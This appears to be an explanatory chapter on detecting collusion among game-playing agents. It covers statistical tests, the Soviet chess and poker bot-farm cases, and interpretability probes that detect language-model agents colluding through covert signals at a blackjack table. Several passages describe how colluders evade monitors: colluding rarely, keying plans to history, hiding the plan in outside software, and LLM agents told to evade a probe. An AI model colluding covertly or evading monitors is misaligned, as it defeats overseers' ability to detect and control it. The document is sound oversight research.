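*I*(*X*; *Y*) = sum over *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*)) ]

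If the players choose independently, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*), so the logarithm and the mutual information are both zero. Mutual information is measured in bits, like the capacity of a covert channel.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses the mutual information between agents' actions as a sign of collusion. In experiments, this measure revealed varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where everyone chooses at the same time. The paper also extends the method to poker, where players act in turn and hold hidden cards, and reports that it was effective there too.

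To see how the measure responds to partial collusion, suppose two partners in rock-paper-scissors each play the three moves equally often. In some rounds, both take their move from the same list of random numbers, so they play the same move.

| Rounds in which the partners use the shared list | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| None | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.014 bits |
| 50% | 0.333 bits |
| All | 1.585 bits |

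Each partner still plays every move a third of the time, so neither looks unusual alone. An investigator can find the link only by comparing their moves.

Small amounts of mutual information are hard to detect in a short record, because independent players also match by chance. Over *N* rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the mutual information calculated from the record of two honest players averages about 2.9/*N* bits. Over 100 rounds that is 0.029 bits, twice the true value for partners who coordinate in a tenth of the rounds. Such partners would have to play nearly 500 rounds before their average calculated value reached a level that only 1% of honest pairs exceed.

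### Honest copies of one program

Two copies of a program can look strongly linked without colluding. Suppose two separate entrants use the same program, which always plays the move that would have beaten the outsider's previous move. If the outsider last played rock, both copies play paper. They make the same move in every round, and if the outsider plays its three moves equally often, the mutual information between their moves is 1.585 bits, the same as for partners who always use the shared list.

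The remedy is to compare only rounds in which the players had the same public information. If *Z* is that information, the *conditional mutual information* is:

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = sum over *z* of *p*(*z*) × (mutual information of *X* and *Y* in rounds where *Z* = *z*)

Here, *Z* is the outsider's previous move. After the outsider plays rock, both copies always play paper, so knowing one copy's move adds no information about the other's. Their moves are also fixed after paper and after scissors, so the conditional mutual information is zero. For partners with a secret list of random numbers, it stays at 1.585 bits, because their moves don't depend on the outsider's last move.

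Accounting for past moves works less well when programs respond to a long history. If the honest copies base their moves on the last ten rounds and the investigator accounts for only the last one, the copies will still look linked. Accounting for more rounds splits the record into smaller groups, where chance matches matter more. With three players and three possible moves each, there are 27 combinations of moves in the previous round. If the investigator treats each combination separately, two independent players will show an average of 0.078 bits of estimated mutual information by chance, even over 1,000 rounds.

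An operator can also hide a joint plan by basing it on the history of play. Both programs could use a secret formula to choose their moves from the previous ten rounds. An investigator who accounted for all ten rounds would find no remaining link between the programs' moves, as with the honest copies, and one who accounted for fewer would find a link in both cases. Testing for dependence between moves therefore can't distinguish this kind of collusion from honest copies.

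Comparing copies of the same program with each other helps if there are enough of them. If six entrants use the same program, every honest pair among them should be about equally linked, so a pair with a much stronger link deserves attention. This assumes that honest copies are interchangeable. The method in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), which examines the inside of the models, relies on the same assumption.

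In poker, even honest strangers are linked, because a player who sees a raise will fold more often. Organisers who hold the record of the deal can use a more precise test for card sharing:

*I*(Ben's action; Ann's cards | Ben's cards, everything public so far)

For an honest Ben this is zero, even if Ann runs the same program, because he can learn about her cards only from public information. A positive value means he knows more. But the effect may be rare. In the earlier flush example, a partner's cards changed the decision in only about 3.5% of such hands, so the organisers would need many similar decisions to notice it. The test also misses partners who agree to raise after each other's raises without telling each other their cards.

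### Opponents who keep meeting

In a commercial game with hundreds of thousands of players, organisers also know who plays with whom. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) used this information in an online game where 20 teams fight until one is left. Videos had shown opposing teams standing close together without fighting, then finishing first and second. Although these players were separate people, much of the method also applies to agents run by one operator.

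The researchers analysed two sets of tournament matches, the larger covering 113,060 matches and 173,603 players over three days. Fewer than 100 colluders were known, too few to train a program on, so the researchers looked for pairs of opponents who were unusual in several ways at once. They measured how close together the two players started a match, how close their teams finished, whether they had also played as teammates, and how many matches they shared, including consecutive ones. The game assigns opponents at random among players of similar skill, so two people who keep meeting may have arranged to join at the same time.

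An algorithm called an isolation forest combined these measures into a score for each pair. It repeatedly picks a measure at random and splits the pairs at a random value. An unusual pair has few similar neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to separate from the rest. Pairs that need fewer splits on average are scored as more suspicious.

The algorithm flagged 288 pairs in the larger set and 56 in the smaller one, including all the known colluders. The game's designers then checked the 20 most unusual pairs in each set. They judged that 14 pairs in the larger set were most likely colluding and confirmed 16 in the smaller one.

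These are high success rates for such a rare offence, but the check wasn't fully independent. According to Greige and colleagues, the designers relied most on consecutive matches and repeated close finishes, which the algorithm had also used. The researchers don't report how many colluders the algorithm missed. Some flagged pairs were innocent but unusual, for example because one team always finished far ahead of the other.

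The study also gives reason to think that comparing results with pure chance can mislead. If 20 teams finished in random order, two given teams would take neighbouring places in the top ten in 4.7% of matches, and would do so in exactly three matches out of five only 0.094% of the time. Greige and colleagues describe such results as very unlikely, yet in the larger set 6,771 pairs of opponents, about 6% of those compared, ranked in the top ten with an average difference of at most two places. The designers estimate that the game has only about 500 colluders a month.

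Most of these pairs were therefore probably honest, and the assumption of random finishes was wrong. Good teams tend to survive until late in the match, which puts them close together in the ranking. With random finishes, two teams would be seven places apart on average, but opponents who met repeatedly in this game were about five apart.

An operator's accounts don't need to be friends or former teammates, so they could easily avoid that warning sign. They still have to get into the same matches, which is harder to hide. In a tournament where the organisers arrange every match, though, frequent meetings between accounts are not evidence of collusion.

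### Draws between Soviet chess players

Tournament results alone can provide evidence of collusion when the suspected players can be compared with outsiders. Soviet chess players after the Second World War are a well-known case. Unlike agents run by one operator, they had careers of their own, but they all belonged to a federation that wanted a Soviet player to win, no matter which one.

A win in chess was worth one point and a draw half a point. Two partners who agree to draw share one point in total, as they would after a real game, so they gain nothing directly from that game. But they avoid tiring play and the risk of a loss, and can save their effort for foreign opponents. A collusion table for the drawn game would miss this benefit because it comes in later games.

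In *Did the Soviets collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) tested whether the Soviet players acted as such a cartel. They used results from 1940 to 1978, including international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national ones. The national tournaments are a useful comparison because they had no foreign players for the Soviets to gain an advantage over.

Soviet players won all five Candidates tournaments in the analysis. These tournaments selected the challenger for the world championship. Moul and Nye estimate that the chance of such a sweep was 60% if the players colluded and 25% if they didn't. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) describes an earlier version of the study, which estimated the chance at over 75% with collusion and under 25% without.

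With the later figures, the sweep is 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without it, which would raise a 50% prior probability of collusion to about 71%. This is modest evidence, because the Soviet players were also strong enough to win often without help. The pattern of draws is more informative than the list of winners, as long as the analysis allows for the players' strength. Two equally good players often draw without colluding, and so do two copies of a careful program.

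### Why most flagged pairs can be honest

Suppose a site has 100,000 pairs of players, of which 100 collude. A test catches 95% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It finds 95 colluding pairs and raises 999 false alarms, since 1% of 99,900 is 999. Of the 1,094 flagged pairs, only 95 are guilty:

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

Even though the test sounds accurate, an organiser who banned everyone on the list would be wrong about more than nine pairs in ten, because honest pairs outnumber colluding ones by 999 to 1. This can happen on a site with only 448 players, who form just over 100,000 pairs.

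The result depends mostly on the rate of false positives, as this table shows for a test that still catches 95% of colluders:

| Honest pairs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged pairs that collude |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A stricter threshold usually catches fewer colluders too, so the last row would be hard to achieve. It would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test flags fewer than 0.01% of honest pairs, an organiser would have to try it on about 30,000 honest pairs with no false alarms. The poker experiment had 89 pairs that weren't deliberate colluders.

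A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Such a test, with the same error rates as the first, would flag about 90 colluding pairs and 10 honest ones among the 1,094 already flagged. But two tests of the same record are unlikely to be that independent. If the first flagged two honest copies because they play alike, the second may well flag them too.

Researchers can reveal this problem by including honest players who look suspicious in their experiments, as Mazrooei and colleagues did with the accidental colluders. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) similarly tests monitors of a model's internal activity on groups that coordinate honestly in private and on agents that refuse an instruction to collude. In an analysis of play records, the honest group should include at least weak players and copies of the same program.

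Mazrooei and colleagues present their scores as a guide to whom to investigate first, not as proof. Greige and colleagues take the same view, and would rather miss a colluder than ban an honest player. The designers needed about three minutes to check an obvious case, so reviewing all 288 pairs in the larger set would have taken them two working days if every case had been obvious.

### Short records and cautious colluders

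The poker experiment used far more data than most investigators will have. Each pair met 12 different third players, so the pair's score came from 12 million hands. Even the reduced version used 1.2 million hands per pair. Mazrooei and colleagues compare this smaller sample with the number of hands professional online players play, which is often more than 400,000 a year. But two such players would have to play all their hands at the same table for three years to produce 1.2 million hands together.

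With the full record, the 95% margin of error was about 15 thousandths of a big blind. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hands, so with a hundredth of the hands it would be about 150 thousandths, more than the strong colluders' score. Organisers who have the submitted programs can avoid this problem by having the suspected programs play extra games, provided that they behave the same way in those games.

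Colluders can make detection even harder by colluding less often. If a pair colludes in only one hand in ten, its average score falls to about a tenth, and an investigator needs about 100 times as many hands to detect it with the same confidence. The pair's profit per hand also falls to a tenth, but across 100 times as many hands it earns ten times as much before detection as a pair that colludes in every hand. Tests based on mutual information have the same weakness, since coordinating in a tenth of rounds leaves only about a hundredth of the dependence.

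Laasonen and Smed tested soft play, in which colluders spare each other, in a simple game where eight programs collect pills and can freeze each other with a ray. They recorded how often each player hit each other player and searched for groups whose members rarely hit one another. In the simplest set-up, which had two colluders, three of the four search algorithms found the pair in most games. Each colluder won 11 of the 50 games, compared with an average of 4.7 for the other players.

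All the algorithms failed when the colluders sometimes shot each other. But these colluders won only 5.5 games each, while the others won 6.5, so soft play no longer helped them win. It still slightly improved their ratio of hits scored to hits taken. The algorithms also had an easier task than a real organiser would, because Laasonen and Smed left open how to decide whether a game has any colluders.

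Operators can also use moves that make sense anyway as the trigger for help, like those behind the false trail in the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Slany and Kienreich note that collusion is even easier to conceal in games with degrees of cooperation, where a helper can give away a little at a time. Over enough games, the records would still show the transfer of points, but they would also show losses by an honest program that others can exploit.

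### Coordination without a common owner

Even a convincing pattern of coordinated play doesn't show whether one operator runs the agents. Separately owned programs can learn the same moves that one operator would have planned, as in the Lemonade Stand tournaments, and then even a much longer record may not show which of the two happened.

*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) presents a test of whether separately owned agents that set prices behave competitively, for use when the regulator doesn't know what each agent is trying to maximise. Game organisers have an easier task because they know the scoring rules. But if a test rejects the hypothesis that two players are competing, organisers can't tell from the result whether the players share an owner, made a deal or adapted to each other.

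In the chess case, results can indicate that Soviet players drew with one another too often, but not whether the federation ordered the draws or the players arranged them on their own. Testimony can provide direct evidence of an agreement. *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, quotes testimony that Petrosian, Geller and Keres agreed to draw their games at the 1962 Candidates tournament, though a blog post is a weak source.

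An operator can also hold any number of seats without leaving a trace of collusion in the game records, if each of its programs plays honestly for its own seat. Organisers can therefore enforce a rule against soft play mainly from those records, but they need other evidence, such as account and payment data, to enforce a limit of one account per person.

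## Finding collusion inside the models

Records of play show what agents did, but not why two agents' choices match. If the agents are language models that the organiser runs, the organiser can also examine the calculations that produce each move.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the experiments below, each list has 5,120 numbers. Activations depend on all the text up to that point, including secret instructions, so they can carry information that doesn't appear in the model's public messages.

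A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a particular kind of information in these numbers. To build one for collusion, researchers collect activations from colluding and honest agents and find the weights that best separate the two groups. If *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are an agent's activations at one layer and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, then:

Probe score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

The usual measure of a detector is its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two colluding groups score 5 and 3, and two honest groups score 4 and 1. The colluding group scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still work poorly in practice, because an organiser who must avoid accusing honest players can only use a strict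 threshold, and the detector may miss many colluders at that threshold.

### Committees and a blackjack table

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one kind of collusion and tested them on others. Each test runs four agents on the same model. In colluding runs, two of them get secret instructions and a private channel, and the researchers record activations when the agents speak in public.

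In each training run, a committee makes a decision. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver, and two members secretly know that a major donor favours the patient with the weaker claim. The researchers wrote 50 such scenarios and kept the 36 colluding runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

A second set of tests, called Transfer, has six other kinds of task. In one, a programmer submits code with a hidden security flaw and a friendly reviewer comments only on its style. In another, two analysts promote a stock they secretly own.

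The third set is a blackjack game in which a spotter and a bettor sit with two honest players at a public table. Card counters add one for each low card they see and subtract one for each ten, face card or ace. A high count means the remaining cards favour the players, so it makes sense to bet more. The spotter gets the current count before each hand and passes it on through casual table talk.

The pair invents a new code before every game. In one code, the spotter complains about the weather when the count is negative, asks a question about the game when it is neutral, and talks excitedly about the table's luck when it is high. The bettor then bets $0, $25 or $150 respectively. Blackjack players bet against the house, so the casino loses money to this scheme rather than the honest players. It is still a good test of whether an organiser can find a covert channel at a game table.

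Language models that monitored the table talk did badly unless they knew what to look for:

| Monitor | Colluding games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also shown examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
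| Claude Sonnet 5, shown committee examples | 11 | 0 |

The bets also contained evidence. The bettor's stakes had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, while the other players' correlations were close to zero. But an honest player who counted cards without help would show the same pattern.

### From four scores to one verdict

A probe gives each agent a score, and the organiser has to turn these into a verdict on the group. Suppose the four scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. Rose and colleagues tried five methods, of which the simplest takes the highest score, here 2.1. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the lowest two scores from the average of the highest two:

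Deception Split = (2.1 + 1.7)/2 − (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = 2.0

Taking the highest score works well when one colluder stands out, while Deception Split works well when two colluders both look moderately suspicious. Two other methods each train another classifier, one on the average and spread of the scores and the other on all four agents' activations. The fifth, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the probe. The researchers argue that no method is likely to be best for every group size and strength of signal.

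Deception Split also assumes that there are exactly two colluders. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* drops this assumption by comparing groups of every size. If *C* is a possible group of colluders with *k* members at a table of *n*, its score is:

*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*))

For each group size, the method needs to check only the highest-scoring agents. In the example, the top agent alone gets 1.39, the top two get 2.0 and the top three get 1.50, so the method picks the pair.

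### Near-perfect scores, with exceptions

The probes separated colluding committees from honest ones almost perfectly, even in subject areas left out of training. The next table shows how they did on the other tests. Each range runs from the worst of the five methods to the best.

| Model | AUROC, Transfer | AUROC, blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
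| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

For every model, at least one method scored 0.99 or higher in blackjack, but an organiser has to choose a method before knowing which will work. With GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 in blackjack, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

Strict thresholds lower the results further. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method on the Transfer tasks with Llama caught only 38% of colluding groups. In blackjack, one method caught every colluding game without a false alarm, but the test included only 20 honest games, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

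Collusion was also harder to detect at larger tables. With two colluders among eight agents on Qwen3-32B, the AUROC fell to between 0.45 and 0.64 on Transfer but stayed at nearly 1 on blackjack.

The probes also did poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. In an experiment that Rose and colleagues adapted from other researchers, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on these rounds. It isn't clear that the agents were colluding, since some may just have judged badly.

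### What a pair shares that others don't

Probes must be trained on examples of known colluders. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* presents J-PACT, a method that needs no such examples. It compares the agents at one table and looks for a pair that shares something the others lack.

J-PACT first translates activations into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens uses the average effect of small changes in a middle layer on the model's final layer, which shows which words an activation makes the model more disposed to produce later. J-PACT then describes each agent's activations as a weighted mixture of at most 25 words and calculates each word's share of the mixture. For any word, the overlap between agents *i* and *j* is:

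Overlap(*i*, *j*) = √(*i*'s share × *j*'s share)

Suppose the word "secret" has a share of 0.09 for Ann, 0.04 for Ben, and 0.01 each for Cas and Dee. Ann and Ben's overlap is √(0.09 × 0.04), or 0.06. Ann's overlap with either Cas or Dee is 0.03, and Ben's is 0.02, so the average is 0.025. The pair's contrast for this word is therefore 0.06 − 0.025, or 0.035. Negative contrasts count as zero.

Words that appear in every agent's activations because of the task mostly cancel out, since the pair shares them with the other agents. J-PACT averages the contrasts over words, layers and turns, and reports the pair with the highest average.

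At a table of four, the colluders may be the pair J-PACT names or the other two. To score Ann and Ben, J-PACT subtracts their average overlap with Cas and Dee, and it subtracts the same average to score Cas and Dee. If Ann and Ben are colluding, their secret plan may make them stand out, but Cas and Dee may stand out instead because they share an honest concern that the colluders lack. J-PACT has no information about which words indicate guilt, so it can only show that the table splits into these two pairs.

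When J-PACT flagged a colluding run, it found the right split in 99% of committee runs and all blackjack games, compared with 33% for a random choice. The ambiguity should shrink with more players, because each honest pair would share its concerns with other honest players, but the experiments had only four agents.

The next table compares J-PACT's AUROC with that of trained probes, averaged over the five methods.

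| Model | Committees, J-PACT / probes | Transfer, J-PACT / probes | Blackjack, J-PACT / probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

J-PACT improves as it observes more turns. Its average AUROC in blackjack rose from 0.88 after one round to 0.99 after seven.

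It fails on Transfer because of its assumptions. All agents must run on the same model, because activations from different models aren't directly comparable. They must also have the same role, so that no honest pair shares more than the others do. A programmer and three reviewers break this rule, and so would players with different secret roles in a game. Two honest poker players might break it too, if one operator gave both the same long strategy prompt and the other players had different ones.

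The same paper provides good evidence that activations can reveal a covert channel. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers looked in the bettor's activations for words linked to the hidden count. These words matched the true count more often than any other, and were rare when the same agent had honest instructions. The researchers then swapped the activation patterns for "hot" and "negative" while the bettor was reading. The bettor interpreted 57% of negative signals as hot, up from 2% before the swap, while swapping random words had no such effect. The bettor was therefore using these patterns to decode the spotter's remarks.

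### Told to collude, or colluding?

In these experiments, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests this possibility and two other ways an evaluation can overstate a detector's performance.

The researchers reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, most of them running on Qwen3-14B. There were 1,000 attempts at collusion, of which 412 succeeded. The 1,900 comparison groups included several kinds of agent that a careless detector would confuse with colluders:

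- Refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part.
- Honest coordinators had a private channel and a secret briefing, but the briefing asked them to make sure that the committee examined the evidence properly.
- Other agents openly preferred the colluders' option, or had a public message from the chair in its favour.

*Outcome leakage* occurs when researchers score a run after its result is known. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. For language models that judged the conversations, the AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Researchers can avoid this leakage by scoring every attempt before the vote, including attempts that fail. The paper says the original committee tests had this flaw. Rose and colleagues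 are inconsistent about when they took their measurement, with one passage placing it during the discussion and another at the final recommendation.

*Instruction presence* is the more serious problem. A probe trained by the original method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

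Training a new probe with refusers among the honest examples seemed to solve this. The new probe separated the two groups perfectly and caught 86% of attempts with 1% false alarms. But the refusers' prompts differed from the colluders' by the note about refusing, which the probe could have used to tell them apart. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and rescored the same replies, the AUROC dropped from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeat tests with a code-review task and two other models, it dropped to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop. But the probe also flagged 59% of runs in which colluders got the instruction and never acted on it.

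Monitors that only read the conversation can't detect collusion that leaves no trace there. This limit, the *public-record ceiling*, affects how they compare with the probe. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so a reader had little to find. The best classifier the researchers could build from agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts. The probe's large lead therefore came mostly from its access to the effects of the secret instruction, rather than from better analysis of the public evidence. The ceiling may be higher in a card game, where the organiser also has the hands and bets.

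The researchers didn't test J-PACT, but its experiments have the same weakness. The colluding pair had read a secret briefing and held a private conversation, so two honest coordinators might stand out in the same way. This objection applies less to the swapping experiment, because the count in the bettor's activations changed from hand to hand while the instruction stayed the same.

### What is left without the instruction

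The agents' decisions about whether to collude leave some trace inside the models. The researchers gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to join. They then trained a *decision probe* to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. All of these agents had the same prompt, so the probe couldn't use the instruction to tell them apart.

They also tested collusion without any instruction, by training copies of the model on successful colluders' replies and leaving out the instruction that had prompted those replies. In a pilot, these copies voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while copies trained on honest coordinators' replies never did. An operator could do something similar by training a program to help its partners and then entering it in a game with an innocent prompt.

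| Comparison (AUROC) | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free to choose: joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Copies trained on colluders' or honest replies | 0.995 | 0.93 |

Both probes could still identify the copies trained to collude when tested on messages written before any of those copies had argued for their option in public. So Rose and colleagues' broader claim, that activations contain evidence of collusion missing from the public conversation, still holds. But the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected a trace of the training text instead of a goal.

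The probes were less reliable than the claim of near-perfect detection suggests. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best version of the decision probe caught 45% of ordinary attempts at collusion, and its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly. On the copies trained to collude, it raised no false alarms but found only 14% of colluding runs. The other probe found all of them, but also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. An organiser would have to set a new threshold for each game, using runs known to be honest.

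Colluders can also try to hide. When the researchers told agents that a monitor was examining their internal state, the probe trained with refusers caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. When they also told colluders to evade the monitor, the probe caught 55%, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. An operator who trained its agents against a probe might hide collusion better, but the researchers left this for later work.

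### Who has the weights

All these methods require the activations of every agent at the table. An organiser can record them if entrants submit their models' *weights*, the numbers set during training, and the organiser runs the models itself. It could also require everyone to use one open-weight model on the organiser's machines, which would help to meet J-PACT's conditions too. In either case, the organiser would normally have the prompts and could first check them for an instruction to collude. A probe is most useful when the operator has trained the agents to collude or disguised the instruction.

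Even full access to the model may not reveal collusion, because an operator can keep the plan in ordinary software outside it. In Risk, for example, the software could use a shared list of random numbers to choose a target, then tell each of two agents to attack the green player. The instructions wouldn't need to mention a partner, so the agents' activations might contain nothing about collusion. None of the three papers tests this arrangement.

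Game organisers rarely have such access. A poker site, for example, receives only the moves that the operator's machines send. If the operator rents a closed model over the internet, only the model's provider can record its activations. The provider could run a probe, but it may not know which requests come from the same table.

An operator asked to name its model can declare a well-known open-weight model but play with a different one, or with a copy it has secretly trained to collude. If the organiser then runs the declared model on the recorded game, it gets the activations of a model that never played. Without proof of which model chose the moves, the organiser can't use a clean probe result to judge the agents that played.

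## Establishing who controls each player

Joint control is a fact about people and organisations, so an organiser usually has to look for evidence of it outside the game and the models. Agents can share an operator without colluding, as the copies of Pluribus did, and agents with different operators can still cooperate, as the Lemonade Stand programs did.

Gambling rules can also treat controlling several seats separately from collusion. AGCO, the gambling regulator in Ontario, Canada, requires sites to stop anyone from taking more than one seat at a table, and separately requires measures against collusion and bots. A site can enforce the seat rule without proving that the extra seat caused other players to lose money.

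The same approach can work for shared money. HeadTopics' *Hustler Casino suspendiert Britney Jing und Chengsi Ye wegen Interessenkonflikts* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles casino suspended two players from its broadcasts because one had a financial stake in the other at the same table. The casino had examined video and hand records and found no collusion or soft play. The case involved two people rather than one operator, but the suspension likewise didn't depend on how they had played.

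An honest player normally holds the account, decides the moves and collects the winnings. An operator with many accounts can divide these roles among different people. An audit that checks only the name on each account may then miss the operator.

### How one operator can pass as many players

*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) explains why a network of strangers' computers with no central administrator can't reliably tell how many distinct members it has. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several members' machines in case one member is dishonest, but this helps only if the machines belong to different people. A *Sybil identity* is one of several identities that a single person or organisation presents as if they were separate.

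A member of a network learns about the others only from their messages, and one computer can send messages under any number of names. If no authority issues identities, the member can test newcomers or rely on other members to vouch for them.

A useful test demands something that one computer can't do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard puzzle within a few seconds. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. If the operator has *ρ* times the resources of that computer, it can pass as several members:

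Number of identities = *ρ*, rounded down

An operator whose server is 40 times as fast as the oldest laptop in the network can present 40 identities if everyone must solve the test puzzle at the same time. If newcomers take the test at different times, the server can solve one puzzle after another and present any number of identities. Vouching doesn't solve the problem, because an operator that gets enough identities past the test can have them vouch for the rest.

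Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, Sybil identities are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among the members.

The organiser of a game is a central authority because it decides whom to admit. But a site that opens an account for anyone with an email address gives up most of this control, because one person can get many addresses for free. The site can ask for official identity documents, such as passports. A different genuine passport for each account shows that the documents belong to different people, but not that those people play independently.

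### Bot Farm Corporation

The poker operation Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp, shows how much an operator can do with other people's identities. Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024), in *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, trace it to a group of mathematically talented students in Siberia. Bloomberg's podcast about the investigation, *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024), describes how the group franchised its poker program to partners, who ran their own bot farms and paid the group a share of their winnings. The group later dropped the franchise and sold the program to anyone who wanted it.

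Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, which quotes the original article, describes a typical farm. The partner rented an office and computers and hired employees to run the software. The farm also needed hundreds of real people to open "clean" accounts for the bots and prove their identity if a site asked. BF Corp offered different versions of the program for different stakes and types of poker, and at one point made $10 million a year selling access.

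It is hard to say how many operators this arrangement had. Two accounts from the same farm were clearly under joint control. Two accounts from different farms had different managers, but BF Corp took a share of their winnings and had written the program that chose their moves. An organiser could reasonably have treated BF Corp as the operator of all the farms at that time. Once the group sold the program outright, two buyers might have shared nothing but the software.

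These facts don't establish collusion. A strong program takes money from weaker players without a partner's help, and a farm can spread its bots over different tables and sites.

Some bots play with the organiser's consent. Bloomberg found that some poker clubs, private groups that run their own games, invited bots to keep their tables busy. The group behind BF Corp started a company called Deeplay to sell bots to poker sites. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), the Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel says that sites have no commercial incentive to exclude every bot account, because all accounts earn them money. A site that audits its own players therefore has a conflict of interest.

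### Names, devices and addresses

An audit of who controls each player usually starts with identity documents. These prevent an operator from inventing people, as Slany and Kienreich did when they entered programs in the name of a fictitious Romanian student, but the operator can still rent accounts from real people, as BF Corp's partners did. Those people are *nominees*, who lend their names to accounts that somebody else controls.

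GeoComply's *Poker Integrity* points out that an identity check doesn't reveal whether one person is running several accounts through remote-control software. GeoComply sells tools for checking devices and locations, so it has an interest in making this point, but the BF Corp case supports it.

Identity checks also create a store of sensitive data. *Millions of online poker players data leaked on the internet* (2011) describes a reported leak from the poker site Ultimate Bet that covered 3.5 million players and included names, street addresses, birth dates and deposit methods. *Hacking ClubWPT Gold* (Curry) describes how researchers used the password "123456" to enter the test version of a poker site's administration panel, which could display players' identity records. The test version held only dummy accounts, so the researchers exposed no real players. Still, many honest players would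 have to trust a system like this with their data so that the site could catch a few operators.

Next, the site can compare devices and network addresses. If two accounts log in from the same computer, someone probably has access to both. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because everyone in a household or student residence may use the same internet connection. An operator can avoid both links by buying a cheap computer for each account and renting a *residential proxy*, which sends traffic through somebody else's home connection.

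A player whose computer contains remote-control software may be a victim of cheating. Mediafax's *Un hacker a trișat la poker online și ar fi câștigat milioane* (2026) relays a WIRED report about a hacker who hid such software in two programs that professionals use to manage several tables. Security experts estimated that the compromised programs reached more than a thousand users. The hacker watched the cards of selected high-stakes players. A site that treated the software as proof of joint control could have banned the people he was cheating.

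To find such software, the site has to look at what else is running on a player's computer. This is more intrusive than recording an address, and it gives the site access to information unrelated to poker.

### Money and hours of play

An operator that uses nominees still has to collect the winnings. If 40 accounts at 40 addresses withdraw to one bank account, the site has strong evidence of a common beneficiary, and a shared household can't explain it. The operator can hide this link by having every nominee withdraw to their own account, keep a fee and pass on the rest. The site then sees 40 ordinary withdrawals, and perhaps only a bank or an authority with legal powers can trace the money further.

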